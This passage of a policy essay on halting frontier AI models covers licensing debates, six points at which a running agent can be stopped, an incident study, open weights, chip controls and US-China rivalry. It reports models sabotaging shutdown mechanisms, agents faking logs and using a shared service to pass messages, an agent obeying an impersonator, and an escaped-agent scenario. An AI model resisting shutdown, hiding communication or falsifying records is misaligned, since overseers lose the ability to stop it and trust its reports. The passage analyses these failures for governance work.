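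Legislators could reduce this advantage by paying for the evaluations of new entrants. It would be harder to stop large companies from influencing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on methods for measuring AI's role in developing AI, and wants those developers to supply measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. A company could honestly favour a test that its own safeguards happen to pass.

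Government evaluators would need the companies' expertise but could publish their methods and keep the final say. Khan also questions the need for a new industry of private evaluators when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could examine that many companies themselves and would not depend on them for fees. But government staff answer to the same administration that might want to punish a developer, so at least one independent evaluator should see the same evidence.

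### The case against licensing

A sceptic could accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a power to block its deployment. Officials who approve a model that later helps an attacker will face hearings and bad press. If they hold back a model that would have found a hundred software flaws or sped up the search for a drug, few people will know. They therefore have a reason to delay whenever they are unsure, as they nearly always will be about a new model.

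Delay is expensive even for a developer that eventually gets permission. Ball argues that companies are building data centres assuming they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve about a hundred approved customers. If investors came to expect long, unpredictable reviews, they would put less money into computing, and some useful systems would never exist.

Ball also had direct experience of how officials use such powers, having worked on the administration's AI plan before the June order. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports his complaint that officials departed from the plan's spirit when they imposed global export controls "with about 90 minutes' notice". At the Foundation for American Innovation in June, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He made this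 criticism before joining a company that such rules would affect, and the government's later secrecy supports it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law regulate large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. Instead of judging each release, a regulator could check whether a company tests its models properly, protects their weights and listens to its safety staff. Such rules would cover internal use and would not become outdated with each new model. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and a regulator that had only approved the company's procedures would need some other way to stop that model's deployment.

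These arguments are powerful against a system in which every model needs permission, because a slow or understaffed agency holds up every developer and officials can delay a model by not answering. They are weaker against a power to halt a model for a limited time on stated grounds. Developers could release a model unless the government acted, so a slow agency would not delay them, and officials would have to renew a halt or let it end.

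The sceptics' alternative would also leave some government control in place, as the delay of GPT-5.6 showed. A clear statute could leave developers freer than they were in the summer of 2026, but only if it replaced the improvised powers. Neither Anthropic's framework nor the Kill Switch bill would stop the Commerce Department from sending another is-informed letter. If Congress adds a careful procedure and leaves the old one available, officials in a hurry will use the old one. A new law should therefore provide the only way to halt a model's domestic deployment on safety grounds and confine export controls to actual exports.

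## Carrying out a halt: running systems, downloadable weights and foreign rivals

A halt order is easiest to carry out on a hosted chatbot. In June, Anthropic cut off all users of two models within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

An agent is harder to stop because the program that acts on the model's output usually runs on a different company's servers than the model does.

### The six places to stop an agent

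Perez describes six places where someone could interrupt a running agent, and none of them stops everything.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model developer | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Organisation using the agent | Cuts off one tool, such as a payment account | The program, which may retry or find another route |
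| The program's server | That organisation or its cloud company | Ends the program there | The model; someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model developer | Ends answers to requests | The program, with actions already under way |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processing power | Chips already sold, since export controls cover buying them, not using them |
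| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Shuts down the equipment on site | Everything elsewhere; the cut may also damage logs |

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent starts ordering a hundred times too much stock. If the model's developer blocks the wholesaler's account, the agent can't plan new orders, but the program that runs it may still send the forty orders in its queue. The wholesaler can stop those by revoking the agent's access to the payment account, unless the agent has stored a company card number. Shutting down the program's server also stops them if no copy of the program is running elsewhere. None of these steps cancels orders that suppliers have already accepted.

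Perez points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face revealed a place to intervene that is not on this list, the shared software service that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board.

An effective halt may therefore need several companies to act together, but no law in Perez's survey provides for this or covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The EU AI Act mostly sets out whom each company must notify, and doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Voluntary cooperation can work, as it did when security companies and internet registries worked together from late 2008 to contain the Conficker computer worm. But one participant called that group a "coalition of the willing", and any member could have left.

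Perez would let an oversight agency give emergency orders to cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Everyone needed to carry out a stop would have to agree on a plan before deployment. Such orders are a sensible addition to the power to order a developer to act, since the developer may control only two of the six places. The orders would have to name the activity to stop, because one data centre can serve thousands of unrelated customers.

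The controls also have to work without the agent's cooperation. Perez cites an experiment with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the developer's standing instructions, which are meant to outrank the user's. These tests were artificial. In a benchmark of more realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16%, which is still far too high for anyone to rely on asking the model to stop.

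Agents can also obey the wrong person. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Anyone who builds an emergency stop for an agent has to make sure an attacker can't use it.

### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a system suddenly can cause harm. In a chemical plant, cutting the power may set off the explosion that the operator wanted to prevent, so engineers design a shutdown sequence in advance. Under American workplace safety law, a court order to stop dangerous work must leave time for a "safe and orderly" end. An AI agent that manages deliveries or a computer network may need a similar shutdown sequence, in which it finishes or cancels each open task before it loses access.

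Hospitals, banks and utilities need a way to keep working when their AI systems are interrupted. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service, enough to sort emergency patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Existing American rules require continuity plans in such industries, but they don't require the ability to deliver the service without AI. The duty would be expensive, because a hospital would have to keep its staff in practice at work that a model normally does. But it would also make halts less disruptive, so officials could justify acting on weaker evidence.

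Letting critical users such as hospitals keep the model for a few days is reasonable if the danger is misuse by the public, since these users are unlikely to misuse it. It is much riskier if the model itself is behaving dangerously, because their copies may do the same.

Some protections have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Perez suggests a delay before certain actions become final. For example, a bank could hold a large transfer for a while, or a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. An hour's delay on unusually large orders would have given the wholesaler time to cancel them. But delays slow legitimate work, so they make sense only where a mistake would be expensive.

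### Records and proof of compliance

A hasty shutdown can destroy an agent's logs, which investigators need to find out what the agent did, what has to be undone, and whether the halt was justified. Perez found little law on preserving logs, apart from China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, which require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the records. The logs should be kept where the agent can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents faked records in July.

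Officials can check from outside whether a public service has stopped running, but not whether staff still use the model or a copy is running in another data centre. Deletion is also hard to prove, because someone can copy a model's weights quickly, and after further training the copy may be hard to recognise. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An order against a frontier model should therefore give inspectors access to the developer's servers and usage records for as long as the halt lasts.

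### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's incident study is the best available evidence on whether authority or technology is more often missing. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms since 2003. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently apply them to the other 1,400. They removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the rest, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules written in advance and decided the most serious cases personally.

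In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Companies chose to stop the system in 76 of the other 241, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, platforms or cloud providers in 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system in 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either nobody had the authority to order it or nobody had built the technology to carry it out. The table divides those 632 cases first by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

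| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System that only gives an output | 467 | 71 |
| System that assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |
| **All cases** | **506** | **126** |

Authority was missing in 80% of these cases overall, but in only 14% of those involving agentic systems. If a legislature created a power to halt agents without requiring anyone to build the means to do so, halt orders would therefore often be impossible to carry out.

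The overall figure depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act. One could equally argue that the missing element is technology to screen such content reliably. If all 236 informational cases in the first column moved to the second, the share with missing authority would fall from 80% to 43%, though that is an extreme assumption because not all of them involve such content.

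The finding about agents rests on limited evidence. Only six of the 30 cases with missing technology involved software agents, the kind a government is most likely to want to halt in a frontier model. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and includes only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept raising the same political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

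Other limits affect the 80% figure. The database collects failures, so a system that someone switched off in time may not appear in it. Perez also counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. When a security robot knocked into a child at a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case counts as "no stop". The two AI coders agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was possible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the coders had agreed and changed five.

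Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only give an output. This is consistent with the finding about missing technology, because a regulator can suspend a fleet of driverless cars after a crash even if nothing in the car could have prevented the crash. Perez can't tell whether agentic systems were stopped more often because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

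### Open weights after release

These methods all require that someone still control the model. After a developer publishes the weights, a halt can only make the model harder to find or run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face users had made more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if a government got Hugging Face to delete the originals, it would still have to find the derivatives, many of which have other names. Perez found no AI law that applies to the sites where people download models.

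In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment from American networks. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

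A halt on the developer would achieve little in Airbnb's case. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. The assistant would keep running even if a government issued an order to Alibaba or Alibaba decided to withdraw the model.

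An American official could act against Airbnb or its cloud provider instead. Cloud companies are the most useful remaining point of control, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own. These companies could refuse to run a named model, but a customer could get around the ban by renaming the files. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, since a criminal can rent servers abroad or use stolen ones.

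The House committees report that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that, in late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, DeepSeek could not have switched the model off.

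The committees' recommendations mostly concern who may use these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and to introduce a bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product. A power company that kept such a list could find and replace a dangerous model within days. Replacing the model would protect the company from the model's flaws, but not from an attacker who uses the same model.

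### Control through chips

Some researchers would control the chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine three kinds of measure:

- Technical: chips that limit how much computation they perform, or that stop working without a valid licence.
- Traceability: a global register of advanced chips, and checks on who buys them.
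- Regulatory: export controls and limits on production.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent dangerous training runs, not to stop finished models. They mention thresholds of 10^20 operations a second for a group of chips and 10^25 operations for a whole training run. At full speed, a group at the first threshold would reach the second in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Inspectors who learned of a run after it had begun would probably be too late, so the limit would have to be built into the chips or the developer would need permission beforehand. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the thresholds regularly, because developers keep learning to do more with less computation.

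Chip controls are less useful for halting deployment than for halting training, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. A group that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to run one on rented chips. Letting a chip's licence lapse would also stop everything running on it, including work unrelated to the dangerous model.

Perez sees an advantage in licences that the chip's maker or a regulator must renew, because the chip would stop operating if nobody renewed its licence. Officials wouldn't have to notice the danger first. But someone would still have to decide on each renewal, and would need good evidence about what the chips were doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready, and advanced chips already in use lack it.

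### The argument from foreign rivals

The United States can stop American developers from publishing weights, but not Chinese ones. Opponents of halts therefore argue that withdrawing an American model sends its users to Chinese competitors, which gain revenue and influence, and that the world would come to depend on models American officials can't inspect or halt. After the June restrictions, the risk analysis firm RANE warned that they could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models.

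The House report offers some support. American companies told the committees that they chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money. If customers already switch for a lower price, some would surely switch if their usual model became unavailable.

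However, the committees opened their investigation in April, two months before the order against Anthropic, so halts can't have started this trend. The companies they studied used the models for customer support, coding and inventory, which a model weaker than Fable 5 can handle. The committees' evidence is a better argument for cheap American open-weight models than for leaving a dangerous hosted model online.

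How much a halt helps Chinese developers also depends on how far behind they are. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said the gap is generally thought to be about seven months. This fits AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models.

The House Homeland Security Committee argues that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the comparison suggests Zhipu was about five months behind. OpenAI released the stronger Astra the same month.

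The finding is still worrying because Chinese developers appear to have improved quickly at writing exploits. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 couldn't use any of the ExploitBench flaws to run its own code. The finding comes from a competitor of Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

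### Replies to the argument

An eighteen-day halt would use up only about 9% of a seven-month lead, or 12% of a five-month one. The developer can also keep training its next model while deployment is halted, so the technical lead may not shrink at all. But the developer loses income that would have paid for research, and those losses add up if the government halts every release.

A halt could do more harm through the loss of foreign users' trust than through the days of work lost. The June order singled out foreigners, and users in Britain and elsewhere lost Fable 5 because of a decision their own governments had no part in. This gives a foreign hospital good reason to prefer a Chinese model whose weights it can keep on its own computers. Officials could limit the loss of trust by halting a model on the same terms for everyone, publishing their reasons, and warning allied governments beforehand.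 The argument that halts help foreign rivals is therefore strongest against halts like the one in June.

A lead is also useful only if someone uses it. A developer seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals could spend one month on safeguards and still be six months ahead. But it might be less than a month ahead of its American rivals, so no company can safely delay on its own. A government can use the national lead safely if it imposes the same delay on every American developer with an equally capable model. Software companies could use that time to patch the worst flaws in their products.

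Holding back an American model may even slow its Chinese competitors. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. A model is harder to copy while only vetted partners can use it, so restricting access would slow Chinese developers if their progress depends heavily on copying. The committees don't draw this conclusion, and nobody knows how much of the progress comes from copying, but the possibility counts against the assumption that any delay helps China.

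The rivalry argument also rests on the uncertain assumption that China will release whatever the United States holds back. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, and the House committees mention reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The government's reasons may be commercial or strategic, but such a restriction would leave foreign customers with fewer alternatives during an American halt.

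### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the summit and Trump as resisting curbs.

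The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

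Neither government has publicly promised to halt a model, delay the release of weights or let the other inspect its developers. The incident channel is the most useful of these agreements for now. Australia waited about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. If an escaped American agent broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that mistake if the developer had told its own government.

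A stronger agreement could require each country to test its developers' most capable open-weight models before release, and to hold back any that crossed a shared threshold for cyberattack capability. Both governments have reason to want this, because criminals can use a published model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. The agreement would be easier to verify than a limit on secret training, since everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, and either country could then test the model itself. By then it would be too late to stop that model, but a country that found a violation could stop holding back its own models.
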